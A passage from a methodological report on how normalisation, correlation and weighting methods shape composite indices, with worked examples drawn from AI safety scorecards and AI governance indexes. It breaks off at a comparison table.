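An auditor can multiply weights to find how much one point on each indicator adds to the total. Normalisation determines how much real performance must improve to earn that point. Under min-max normalisation, widening the distance between an indicator's bounds from R to R′ multiplies every difference between subjects' scores on that indicator by R/R′. Multiplying the indicator's weight by R/R′ would have the same effect on the ranking.

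Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues use carbon emissions in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* to illustrate how an indicator's influence depends on its scaling as well as its weight. One country emits 3 tonnes and another emits 8. If 3 tonnes earns 100 points and 8 tonnes earns 0, a weight of 0.25 means this indicator contributes 25 points to the gap between their total scores. If only zero emissions earns 100 points and 8 tonnes still earns 0, then 3 tonnes earns 62.5. The weight would have to rise to 0.4 to keep the same 25-point contribution.

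The choice of bounds can decide which country ranks first. The European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index for 2022 includes the percentage of businesses that use AI. The indicator's upper bound was 75 per cent, but Denmark, the highest country, had reached only 24 per cent, so the top score was 32 out of 100. Kelemen and colleagues lowered the bound to 39 per cent, which nearly doubled the indicator's effect. With the same weights and data, Denmark then overtook Finland for first place, and two other pairs of adjacent countries also swapped places. When they set the bounds of all 33 indicators to the lowest and highest observed values, 11 positions changed.

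The Global Index on Responsible AI scores policy indicators against the theoretical maximum of 22 points, whether or not any country reaches it, but scores the outside datasets between the lowest and highest observed values. Suppose the best country on some policy indicator had 18 points. Switching that indicator to observed bounds of 0 and 18 would stretch its differences by 22/18, as if its weight had risen from 4 to 4.9 per cent. Four of the five civil society indicators are already stretched in this way, because the index divides them by 0.8125, the highest value observed, rather than by their possible maximum of 1. Their 2 per cent weight thus has the same effect as a weight of about 2.5 per cent on the original scale.

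Even when two indicators both run from 0 to 100, one can separate subjects much more than the other. Suppose ten companies have scores on three equally weighted indicators that are roughly uncorrelated:

| Indicator | Scores of the ten companies | Standard deviation | Share of variance in the total | Weight on the 0–100 scale that z-scores amount to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a whistleblowing policy | Five at 0, five at 100 | 50 | 62% | 21% |
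| Quality of risk assessment | Evenly spaced from 0 to 100 | 32 | 25% | 33% |
| Benchmark result | One at 0, eight at 50, one at 100 | 22 | 12% | 47% |

With min-max scores, the whistleblowing indicator accounts for most of the variation because it puts every company at one extreme or the other. Z-scores (standardisation) give all three indicators the same spread. On the original scale, this is equivalent to giving the benchmark more than twice the weight of the whistleblowing policy, so the one company with the top benchmark result gains a great deal from the switch. A builder who prefers z-scores because they treat indicators equally is also deciding that a gap matters more when few subjects show it.

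Letter grades have the same problem. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a B+ (3.3) for information sharing and a D+ (1.3) for existential safety. If these were the highest grades in their domains and the lowest in each were an F, the companies' scores would span a range two and a half times as wide for information sharing as for existential safety. Existential safety would then have less influence on the ranking because it was graded more strictly, even though the domains are weighted equally.

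#### Missing data

Leaving out missing values also changes weights, but only for the subjects that lack data. In the Labour and Skills dimension, one enabling condition is skills and literacy and the other is compliance with labour rights. Each has an effective weight of 3 per cent. The source for labour rights covers 116 of the 135 countries. If the builders averaged only the available values, skills and literacy would count for 6 per cent in the other 19. A country with 70 for skills and a true but unrecorded 20 for labour rights would get 70 for the pair instead of 45, and its total would be 1.5 points too high.

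Adeleke and colleagues instead fill most gaps with the average of countries in the same region and income group. This keeps the weights constant, but a country's score depends partly on other countries' data. When their statistical audit compared rankings with and without this step, most countries moved little, but Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine each moved ten places or more. Palestine lacked data for 8 of the 15 enabling conditions, so no method of filling gaps could make its score on that pillar reliable.

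### Measuring influence when components overlap

After an auditor has checked the scales, correlation can still separate weight from influence. A component that moves with the others gets support from their weights as well as its own. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a component's influence by the share of the variance in final scores that it explains:

S_k = V[E(y | x_k)] / V(y)

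Here y is the final score and x_k is the score on component k. E(y | x_k) is the average final score of subjects with a given score on that component. To estimate S_k, an auditor fits a curve that predicts the final score from the component score, then divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the final scores. The result is the fraction by which the variance of the final scores would fall, on average, if all subjects had the same score on the component. If the curve is a straight line, S_k is the squared correlation between the component and the final score, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

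For standardised components with straight-line relationships, the measure follows from the weights w and the correlations r:

S_k = (Σ_j w_j r_kj)² / (Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j r_ij)

Suppose an index gives equal weight to safety policy, risk assessment and security. Policy and risk assessment correlate at 0.9, and security is independent of both. With each weight set to 1, the denominator is 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8. Policy and risk assessment each explain 1.9² / 4.8, or 75 per cent, of the variance, while security explains 1 / 4.8, or 21 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because policy and risk assessment explain mostly the same variance.

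Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) separate this shared part from the rest in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*. They predict each component from the others, keep only the part they couldn't predict, and measure how much of the final score it explains. In the example, only 4 of safety policy's 75 percentage points aren't shared with other components. If nearly all of a component's influence is shared, changing its weight may change the scores very little.

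This also explains why deleting a component can give a different impression of its influence. If the builder deletes safety policy, the new scores still correlate at 0.94 with the old ones, because risk assessment carries much the same information. If the builder instead deletes security, which explains far less variance, the correlation is lower, at 0.89. An auditor should therefore say whether "influence" means a component's agreement with the final score or the change in scores when the component is removed.

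#### Results for well-known indexes

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six published indexes. Some of the widest gaps between weight and influence were these:

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income per head | 33% | 84% |
| | School and university enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 21% |
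| | Employers' opinion | 10% | 54% |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Rule of law and corruption | 20% | 76% |
| | Human development | 20% | 50% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

In the university ranking, employers' opinion had half the weight of the teaching ratio but more than twice its influence. In the Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of enrolment, but the two had nearly the same influence. The index's four indicators correlated at 0.74 on average, so each ranked countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the index's weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components were negatively correlated, so a country's gains on one tended to come with losses on another.

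Indicators with equal weights can also have equal influence. The three components of the 2010 Human Development Index each had a third of the weight, and each explained between 84 and 90 per cent of the index's variance. The components had similar spreads and similar correlations with one another.

When weights are unequal, part of the gap between weight and influence comes from how influence is measured. Variance is a squared quantity, so doubling a component's weight quadruples its contribution if the components are uncorrelated and equally spread. Under those conditions, the responsible AI index's pillars, weighted 60, 30 and 10 per cent, would explain 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the variance. Paruolo and colleagues compare influence with the weights themselves, so such an index would fail their test even though its pillars were uncorrelated. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic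 composites*, allow for the squaring. In their simulation, two of five indicators had double weight, and each should have shared four times as much variance with the total as each of the other three. They did so when all the correlations were nearly equal, but not when the correlations varied widely.

### Why the intended influence is often out of reach

To give standardised components equal influence, a builder can multiply the inverse of their correlation matrix by a column of ones, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example above, this gives safety policy and risk assessment weights of 0.26 each and security a weight of 0.49. Each component then explains 49 per cent of the composite score's variance. Beauducel and Kock give a version of the formula for any intended set of influences and argue that builders who choose weights on principle have no reason to let correlations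 distort them.

However, the formula can produce negative weights. Suppose governance correlates at 0.7 with both transparency and security, while transparency and security correlate with each other at only 0.2. With equal weights, governance explains 93 per cent of the variance in the composite score, and the other two explain 58 per cent each. Even with a weight of zero, governance explains 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for each of the others, because it correlates with both of them. The formula therefore gives governance a weight of −0.5 and the others 0.75 each. A company could then raise its score by weakening its governance, which no publisher could defend.

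Paruolo and colleagues proved that only one set of weights can produce the intended influence, so if that set includes a negative weight, no set of positive weights will work. They tried to match influence to the stated weights in five of their six indexes, and four required negative weights. One of the four was the Index of African Governance, whose builders only wanted five pillars to matter equally.

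The weights needed to give each component its intended influence can be extreme, as the Resource Governance Index shows. It rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining, and gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. To make reporting twice as influential as each of the others, Becker and colleagues needed weights of 1.30 for reporting, 0.12 for the legal setting, 0.05 for the wider environment and −0.46 for safeguards and quality controls. When they allowed only positive weights, reporting got almost all the weight. Becker and colleagues use these results to find components that add little information or whose weights hardly matter. They don't recommend adopting such weights blindly.

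Changing the weights in the AI Safety Index would probably have little effect either. If every pair of its six domains correlated at 0.85, roughly their average, and the domains' scores were equally spread, each domain would explain 87.5 per cent of the variance in the overall score, and less than 1 percentage point of that would be unique to that domain. Doubling a domain's weight would then change the ranking only where companies are close together. These estimates are rough because the index covers only nine companies, and one unusual company could change them considerably.

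#### The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

Adeleke and colleagues report an independent statistical audit that used an adapted version of the European Commission's tool for composite indexes. In the Ethics and Sustainability dimension, the auditors found one largely redundant indicator. Fairness and non-discrimination correlated at 0.93 with the dimension's score, while environmental impact correlated at 0.70. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the score's variance associated with each indicator, 86 and 49 per cent, although each has an effective weight of 3 per cent.

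The audit noted that the team could have given fairness less weight and environmental impact more. The team kept equal weights "for parsimony and communications purposes". That is a reason of convenience, but the choice has little effect on overall results. Moving one percentage point of effective weight from fairness to environmental impact would change the total by only half a point for a country whose two scores are 50 points apart, though this could matter in the middle of the ranking, where many countries have similar scores.

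The audit also removed each indicator in turn. Removing low-carbon electricity changed the ranking most, by a combined 34 places across all countries, but that is only a quarter of a place per country. Fairness was not among the three indicators with the largest effects. Low-carbon electricity correlates at only 0.14 with the rule of law, the other indicator in its cell, so the rule of law carries little of the same information. Still, it is odd that the indicator with the largest effect measures how a country generates its electricity, which may have nothing to do with AI.

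### Weights as rates of exchange

An indicator's influence helps explain why a particular group of subjects ended up in a particular order. It doesn't measure how much a government's or company's score would rise if it improved on that indicator. In a weighted average, that gain depends only on the weights and scales, however strongly the indicators correlate. Munda and Nardo showed that the weights act as rates of exchange between indicators, not as measures of importance.

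In the responsible AI index, for example, a country can offset the loss of one point on AI policy with six points on civil society engagement. The team chose the pillar weights partly by asking how relevant and reliable each pillar was, which doesn't show whether six points for one is a fair exchange. These exchange rates can look strange in real terms. A gender equality policy that earns all 12 points for its document type adds 12/22 × 4, or about 2.2 points, to a country's total. The country could gain the same amount by raising its low-carbon electricity score by 73 points.

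Munda and Nardo recommend choosing weights by asking judges what trade-offs they would accept. The builder describes two countries that differ on only two components and adjusts one score until the judges consider the countries equally good. If they think a gain of 20 points on transparency exactly makes up for a loss of 10 on security, security must have twice the weight of transparency. With N components, N − 1 such judgements are enough to determine every weight, because the weights must add up to 1. Munda and Nardo consider this the only consistent method for a weighted average, but they admit that it is hard to carry out and assumes that the scores are certain. The scores in AI scorecards rarely are, since much of the evidence consists of judgements and companies' own statements.

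Correcting weights for correlation also changes how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another. In the example of safety policy, risk assessment and security, equal weights let a company make up for a point lost on one component with a point gained on any other. The corrected weights make one point of security worth 1.9 points of safety policy, although nobody has decided that security is worth more. The corrected weights also depend on which companies are in the sample. If new companies joined the index and policy no longer correlated with risk assessment, the formula would return all three weights to a third, and existing companies' scores would change even if their conduct had not. A publisher that wants stable incentives therefore has good reason to keep its original weights and publish each component's influence beside them.

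### Double counting or legitimate emphasis

Whether an index counts the same thing twice when two of its components are highly correlated depends on what the components are for. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reflective indicators from formative ones. Reflective indicators are all signs of one underlying quality, as several test questions can be of a student's ability in arithmetic. They are interchangeable, so adding or removing one doesn't change what is being measured. Formative indicators together define the thing being measured, so leaving one out changes the definition.

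Overlap between indicators is desirable in a reflective index, because several imperfect signs of the same quality are more reliable than one. It becomes a problem when the index also covers a second quality with fewer signs and the builder does not group the indicators first.

Most AI governance indexes seem closer to the formative kind. Human oversight and protection against discrimination are separate duties, and performing one doesn't fulfill the other. If well-governed countries tend to do both, that correlation is no reason to give them less credit for the second. da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that the distinction doesn't depend on whether indicators correlate, so we can't use correlation coefficients to determine which kind an index contains.

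An auditor can look instead at where the overlap comes from. Double counting is clearest when one piece of evidence raises several scores. The responsible AI index sometimes accepts the European Union's AI Act as equivalent to a national framework, and one such broad law can address fairness, transparency and human oversight. If a country gets most of its points on all three from a single law, the index counts that law three times. The builders may want this, since the law does cover three subjects, but they should choose it knowingly. Overlap can also come from a shared data source. The index takes both labour rights compliance and access to public information from the World Justice Project, so any bias in that source would affect both indicators.

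The remedy depends on why the indicators correlate. If two indicators rest on the same evidence and measure the same duty, merging them or splitting one weight between them removes the double counting. The Global Innovation Index has used a simple version of this since 2012, giving each component a scaling weight of either 0.5 or 1 to balance their influence. If the indicators measure different duties, reducing their weights because they correlate would reward countries less for doing two good things that often go together.

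Negative correlation needs a different response. The Good Country Index, which rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world, had seven equally weighted components, one of which, international peace and security, correlated negatively with the other six. Becker and colleagues found that it had less than 2 per cent of the components' combined influence instead of the intended 14 per cent. For the Sustainable Society Index, which also had negative correlations, they cite an earlier audit that recommended publishing the components side by side and not averaging them at all.

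## Setting unequal weights: expert judgement, statistics and the user's choice

A builder who thinks some components of a composite score matter more than others has to choose their weights. The builder can ask experts for them, calculate them from the data, or let readers set their own.

### Dividing 100 points

In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the builder averages the points each component receives to get its weight. Suppose four experts set weights this way for a score that compares the invented companies A and B. Company A scores 80 on risk assessment and 50 each on governance and transparency, while company B scores 50 on risk assessment and 70 on each of the other two.

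| | Risk assessment | Governance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Expert 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Expert 4 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 45 | 25 | 30 |

With the average weights, A leads by 63.5 to 61. But if expert 4 wants B to win and puts all 100 points on transparency, the weight of risk assessment falls to 37.5 per cent and B leads by 62.5 to 61.3. If the builder uses medians instead, A stays ahead even after expert 4's change. The medians are then 45, 20 and 30, which rescale to 47, 21 and 32 per cent. According to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, four senior team members each allocated weights for Stanford's country ranking, and the team took the median for every pillar and indicator.

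The OECD recommends budget allocation because it is transparent, straightforward and quick. It works best with fewer than about ten components. Greco and colleagues explain that with more, experts may start to think in circles, because every point they add to one component has to come from another. Experts may also set weights by urgency rather than importance. Someone who thinks companies neglect existential safety might give it 40 points to push them to act. If the companies then improved, the reason for the high weight would disappear, although the danger might be as great as before.

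The result also depends on who takes part. The OECD advises builders to bring together experts with a wide range of knowledge and experience. For the broadest choices, such as how much the economy should count against the environment, it says ordinary voters are the right people to ask. The Stanford team and the Global Index on Responsible AI team both asked only their own colleagues.

According to Adeleke and colleagues, the core team of the responsible AI index divided 100 points among the first edition's pillars, giving 80 to government frameworks and actions together and 20 to non-state actors. The second edition gives 60 per cent to AI policy and 10 per cent to civil society, leaving 30 per cent for enabling conditions, which had no share of the original 100 points.

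Adeleke and colleagues say the new weights preserve the assumption that government action matters most, but the ratio of government's weight to civil society's has risen from 4:1 to 6:1. If the team had reserved 30 per cent for enabling conditions and split the rest in the old ratio, AI policy would have 56 per cent and civil society 14. The team gives civil society a low weight because its influence on policy is indirect and its data are less comparable, but these reasons don't explain why the weight is 10 per cent rather than 14.

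### Comparing components in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, replaces one hard question with many easier ones. An expert compares two components at a time and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose an expert considers risk assessment 3 times as important as governance and 5 times as important as transparency, and governance 3 times as important as transparency. The answers and their reciprocals form a matrix:

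| | Risk assessment | Governance | Transparency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Governance | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Transparency | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, rescaled to add up to 1. With three components, we can calculate them by multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root of the product. This gives 2.47, 1 and 0.41, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the table.

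The expert's answers don't quite agree with one another. If risk assessment is 3 times as important as governance, and governance 3 times as important as transparency, risk assessment should be 9 times as important as transparency, not 5. Saaty's consistency ratio measures such contradictions:

CI = (λ_max − n) / (n − 1), CR = CI / RI

Here n is the number of components and λ_max is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. RI is the average CI for matrices filled in at random, about 0.58 for three components. In the example, λ_max is 3.04, so CI is 0.02 and CR is 0.03. Analysts usually accept ratios below 0.10. *Assessing Financial Statement Risks among MCDM Techniques* (2025), which applies the method to company accounts, tells assessors to revise their judgements if the ratio is 0.10 or more.

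This check catches contradictions that the weights alone can hide. For example, an expert might rate risk assessment 3 times as important as governance, governance 3 times as important as transparency, and transparency 3 times as important as risk assessment. These ratings are circular, but the method still gives each component a weight of one third, as if the expert thought them equally important. The consistency ratio, however, is 1.15.

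Pairwise comparison requires many judgements. With n components, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing all 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index would take 666 judgements per expert. Comparing the six domains with one another, and indicators only within their own domain, would take 129. The OECD points out that n − 1 comparisons are enough to determine the weights. The extra comparisons make the result less sensitive to a single mistake and make it possible to measure contradictions between an expert's judgements.

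An expert can be consistent and still have priorities that few people share. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses a language model in place of an expert panel because recruiting experts takes so much time and effort. The model compares ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training, and its answers have to pass the same 0.10 consistency test as an expert's. Passing shows that the 45 comparisons fit together, but trainers and security staff might have made quite different ones.

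Asking experts which component is more "important" causes another problem, because a weighted average uses their answers as rates of exchange between components. Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, avoids this by asking people to choose between whole profiles, for instance a company with good security and poor transparency or one with the reverse. The analyst infers from many such choices how much of one component people would give up for another. The OECD warns that this takes a large sample and a complicated estimation, which makes it hard to use with a panel of seven.

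### Leaving the weights to reviewers

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers discretion over weights, which can change a grade considerably. Suppose a company deserves an A (4.0) for its legal structure and a D (1.0) for whistleblowing. A reviewer who gives legal structure three quarters of the weight would grade the company 3.25, a B, while one who gives it one quarter would grade it 1.75, a C-. Their grades differ by 1.5 points even though they agree on every fact. The average of the two grades is 2.5, so if only one of these reviewers graded the domain the following year, the company's score would change by 0.75 even if its conduct stayed the same.

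Averaging over more reviewers reduces this effect, but it can't correct for a reviewer who applies different weights to different companies. Perhaps without noticing, a reviewer could give more weight to legal structure when a company has a good one, and to whistleblowing when a company has a good whistleblowing policy.

The advantage of discretion is that a reviewer can interpret one fact in light of another. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well for quality, but that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A fixed formula would add points for the policy and subtract some for the agreement, whereas a reviewer can conclude that the policy is worth little while the agreement is in force.

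Reviewers already explain their grades in writing. If they also recorded the rough weights they used, the institute could publish the average weights for each domain without revealing anyone's grades. Readers would then know whether the governance grade mostly reflects legal structure or whistleblowing.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, fixes its weights in advance and publishes them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) score 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. They use 65 criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0 to 100 per cent.

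Each of the four dimensions has a weight of 25 per cent, but the effective weights of the criteria vary widely, partly because some criteria sit two levels below their dimension and others three or four.

| Criterion | Stated weights | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks in the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5.0% |
| Halts development if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.3% |
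| Involves external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Shares information with peers and governments | 25% × 5% × 33% | 0.4% |
| Promises not to interfere with evaluation findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.2% |

Covering the main risks therefore counts about 27 times as much as promising not to interfere with findings. A few weights also depend on the scores. If outside verification of a company's security measures scores higher than the company's own description and proof of them, the verification score replaces the other two.

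Stelling and colleagues say they weighted each criterion by their own assessment of its importance for effective risk management. They took the criteria from an earlier framework that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That framework gives the choice of criteria a basis outside the team but doesn't justify any particular weight, such as 40 per cent for risk modelling or 5 per cent for transparency. They publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, 65 for each company, but no comparable reasoning for the weights.

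The overall scores range from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
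| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, so even the leaders could improve considerably by copying their competitors. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience managing risk.

Governance has the largest effect on the order at the top. Its scores range from 7 to 49 per cent across the companies, while those for analysis and evaluation range from 5 to 28, so governance separates the companies more at the same weight. If governance had less than about 19 per cent of the total weight and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Below about 14 per cent, Meta would also overtake G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's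 framework.

Scorecards can disagree because they consider different evidence, as well as because they use different weights. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' scorecard but below it in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on written commitments, since other assessments also consider research and the reports companies publish about their models.

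### Weights from correlations

Principal component analysis derives weights from the scores alone. It finds the weighted sum of the standardised components that captures the most variation in them. The analyst calculates the correlation matrix, finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and rescales it to get the weights.

In the earlier index, safety policy and risk assessment correlate at 0.9 and security is independent of both. The eigenvalues are 1.9, 1 and 0.1. The eigenvector for 1.9 gives safety policy and risk assessment a weight of 0.5 each and security a weight of zero. A company could leave its models unprotected without losing a point, because security doesn't vary with the other two components. The formula for equal influence, by contrast, gave security almost half the weight.

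Many builders keep more than one of these weighted sums, which are called factors. The OECD describes a version in which the builder groups components by factor and weights each factor by the variance it explains. If we keep two factors in the example, the first gets 1.9/2.9 of the weight, split equally between safety policy and risk assessment, and the remaining 1/2.9 goes to security through the second. The weights become 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. Keeping the second factor therefore raises security's weight from zero to the largest of the three. A common rule is to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1, and the second factor's eigenvalue is exactly 1.

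Weights derived from real data can be just as sensitive. The OECD applied this version to the Technology Achievement Index using two standard ways of extracting the factors. University enrolment got a weight of 16 per cent with one and 2 per cent with the other.

Index builders like principal component analysis because no expert has to defend the weights, and it can help condense many overlapping indicators. But the OECD notes that it measures overlap, not importance. Greco and colleagues add that it can produce negative weights, and that the weights may change when countries enter or leave the sample. In the AI Safety Index, where most domains rank the companies similarly, the first component would give almost equal weights. Current Harms would get the least weight because its scores correlate least with those of the other domains, even though this difference is why it adds information.

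### Weights from an outcome

If builders could measure the harm they want to prevent, they could use regression to find out which components predict it. With two standardised components, the weight on the first is

b_1 = (r_1 − r_12 r_2) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_1 and r_2 are the components' correlations with the outcome and r_12 is their correlation with each other. Suppose safety policy correlates at 0.6 with a company's freedom from serious incidents, risk assessment correlates at 0.5, and the two components correlate at 0.9. Safety policy then gets a weight of 0.79 and risk assessment gets −0.21, so better risk assessment would lower a company's score. If both components correlated at 0.6 with the outcome, each would get 0.32.

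So a change of 0.1 in one correlation turns a penalty into a reward. With only nine companies, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.87. The AI Safety Index covers too few companies for a regression to estimate weights on its 37 indicators. Even with six domains, the regression would have to estimate six weights and an intercept from nine cases.

The larger problem is measuring the outcome. Greco and colleagues repeat an old objection that if a good measure of the outcome existed, nobody would need the composite score. Some builders use a substitute. The weights in the National Innovative Capacity Index, for example, came from a regression on patents. The nearest equivalent in AI safety might be a count of reported incidents, but a company with more users will probably have more of them, and a company that reports honestly will look worse than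 one that doesn't. The AI Safety Index also scores companies on their major incidents, so using incidents to set its weights would be partly circular. And nobody can use a count of past incidents to decide how much weight to give to preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

Expert forecasts can fill part of this gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their estimates. It recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks.

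A builder could use such estimates to give more weight to domains that address more severe risks. The weights would still rest on judgement, but later events could partly test the experts' estimates. Someone would also have to decide how much each company practice reduces each risk, since a practice that does little to reduce a severe risk should not get a high weight just because the risk is severe.

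### Each subject's most favourable weights

The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each subject the weights that make it look best. For a given company, it chooses weights to

maximise Σ w_k x_k, subject to Σ w_k x_k ≤ 1 for every company and w_k ≥ 0

Each company chooses the weights that maximise the weighted sum of its own scores, provided that no company's sum exceeds 1 under the same weights. A score of 1 means that some set of weights puts the company at least level with all the others. Choosing the weights is a linear programme, so the solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region.

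Take four invented companies with scores on two components:

| Company | Risk assessment | Transparency | Equal weights | Benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 1.00 |
| L | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 1.00 |
| M | 60 | 30 | 45.0 | 0.80 |
| N | 0 | 55 | 27.5 | 1.00 |

For company M, we choose the weights that maximise its score, 60w_1 + 30w_2, while keeping company K's score, 100w_1 + 25w_2, and company L's score, 50w_1 + 50w_2, at or below 1. K and L both score exactly 1 when w_1 = 1/150 and w_2 = 1/75, and M then scores 60/150 + 30/75 = 0.8. No other corner of the region of allowed weights gives M more than 0.65. A company halfway between K and L would have indicator values of 75 and 37.5, and M has 80 per cent of each.

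Company N reaches a score of 1 by putting all its weight on transparency. It did no risk assessment, but it ties for first place and beats M, which is well ahead of it under equal weights.

A builder can prevent such results by limiting the weights. If neither component may have more than twice the other's weight, N's best score falls to 55/75, or 0.73, and N drops behind M. The other three scores stay the same. However, somebody has to choose the limit. Greco and colleagues describe one study that used weights from a panel of experts as limits, which brings back the judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

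The method suits countries that openly pursue different goals. A country that has spent its money on schools, for instance, can let education count for more. Governments can't complain about the weights, because no other weights would have given them a higher score. The method is hard to justify when the components are safeguards, because it lets a company give little or no weight to a safeguard it has neglected.

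We can apply the method to the published letter grades in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic has or shares the highest grade in every domain, so each company scores highest when all its weight is on the domain where it comes closest to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind match Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment, so all three score 1. Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie at 0.63, Meta because of its grade for its safety framework and the two Chinese companies because of their grades for Current Harms. Z.ai's F grades in three of the six domains don't affect its score.

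Ties at the top are a known weakness. In the OECD's example with the Technology Achievement Index, Finland, Sweden and the United States all score 1. A country with the maximum score also can't show any further progress. Because every subject has its own weights, a gap between two scores no longer has a clear meaning.

### Letting readers choose

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Stanford's country ranking, has a slider from 0 to 10 for each of its 8 pillars and 42 indicators. The tool divides each setting by the sum of the settings in its group, so only the ratios matter. If all eight pillars are at 5, each counts for 12.5 per cent. Raising one to 10 increases its weight to 10/45, or 22 per cent. To give it more than half the weight, a user also has to lower the others. With one pillar at 10 and the other seven at 1, the first counts for 59 per cent.

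Adjustable sliders let people who disagree about priorities see how their own weights change the scores, and can show them when their disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. With the default weights for 2023, the United States scores 70 and China 40, so many other settings would leave the United States in front. But sliders can be laborious to use, because someone who wants an indicator to count for 5 per cent of the total has to set two levels of weights and multiply them.

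The published ranking also uses the default weights, so most reports of it still reflect the choices of the four team members who set those weights. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because data were missing for many countries. A user who disagrees can raise the weight of responsible AI. But that pillar consists of six counts of submissions to academic conferences and lacks evidence on what companies and governments actually do, so a higher weight mostly rewards countries whose researchers write more papers on the subject.

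The risk of manipulation is greater when users score their own systems. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a risk score for individual AI systems, with 35 per cent of the weight on the likelihood and impact of harm. Context, governance and residual risk get 15 per cent each, and technical and environmental exposure get 10 per cent each. Organisations can adjust these weights to their field or their appetite for risk. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 for residual risk and 40 for everything else, where higher is worse, which gives a total of 47.5. If its owner cuts the weight of residual risk to 5 per cent and spreads the difference over the other factors, the total falls to 42.5, although the system is no less dangerous. An organisation that uses such a score for oversight should therefore fix the weights before it knows the results, or have someone else set them.

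### How the methods compare

| Method | Who decides | Data needed | How someone could steer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget allocation | A panel | Each expert's 100 points | Choose the panel; give extreme allocations if the builder uses averages |
| Pairwise comparison | A panel | A judgement on each pair | Choose the panel; press experts to revise "inconsistent" answers |
| Reviewers' discretion | Each reviewer, case by case | Evidence on each subject | Choose the reviewers; outsiders can't see the weights |
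| Weights fixed by the authors | The authors | None | Adjust any weight, though outsiders can see the result |
| Principal components | The analyst who picks the factors | Scores for many subjects | Add similar indicators; keep more or fewer factors |
| Regression | Whoever picks the outcome | An outcome and many subjects | Choose a convenient outcome |
| Benefit of the doubt | A formula, within limits someone sets | Scores for all subjects | Add an indicator on which one subject excels; loosen the limits |
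| Sliders | The reader | Published component scores | Choose the defaults |

Company scorecards cover few companies and have no accepted measure of harm, so they provide little data for regression or principal components. Expert judgement is the realistic choice. A scorecard's builder can make the experts' weights harder to manipulate by recruiting people from outside the organisation, using the median weights and publishing every expert's allocation. Country indexes have enough data for the statistical methods, but those methods still can't determine what ought to count.

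The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of experts. In the OECD's 23-country comparison, factor analysis gives high-technology exports 6 per cent of the weight in the Technology Achievement Index, budget allocation gives them 18 per cent and pairwise comparison gives them 21 per cent.

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Pairwise comparison |
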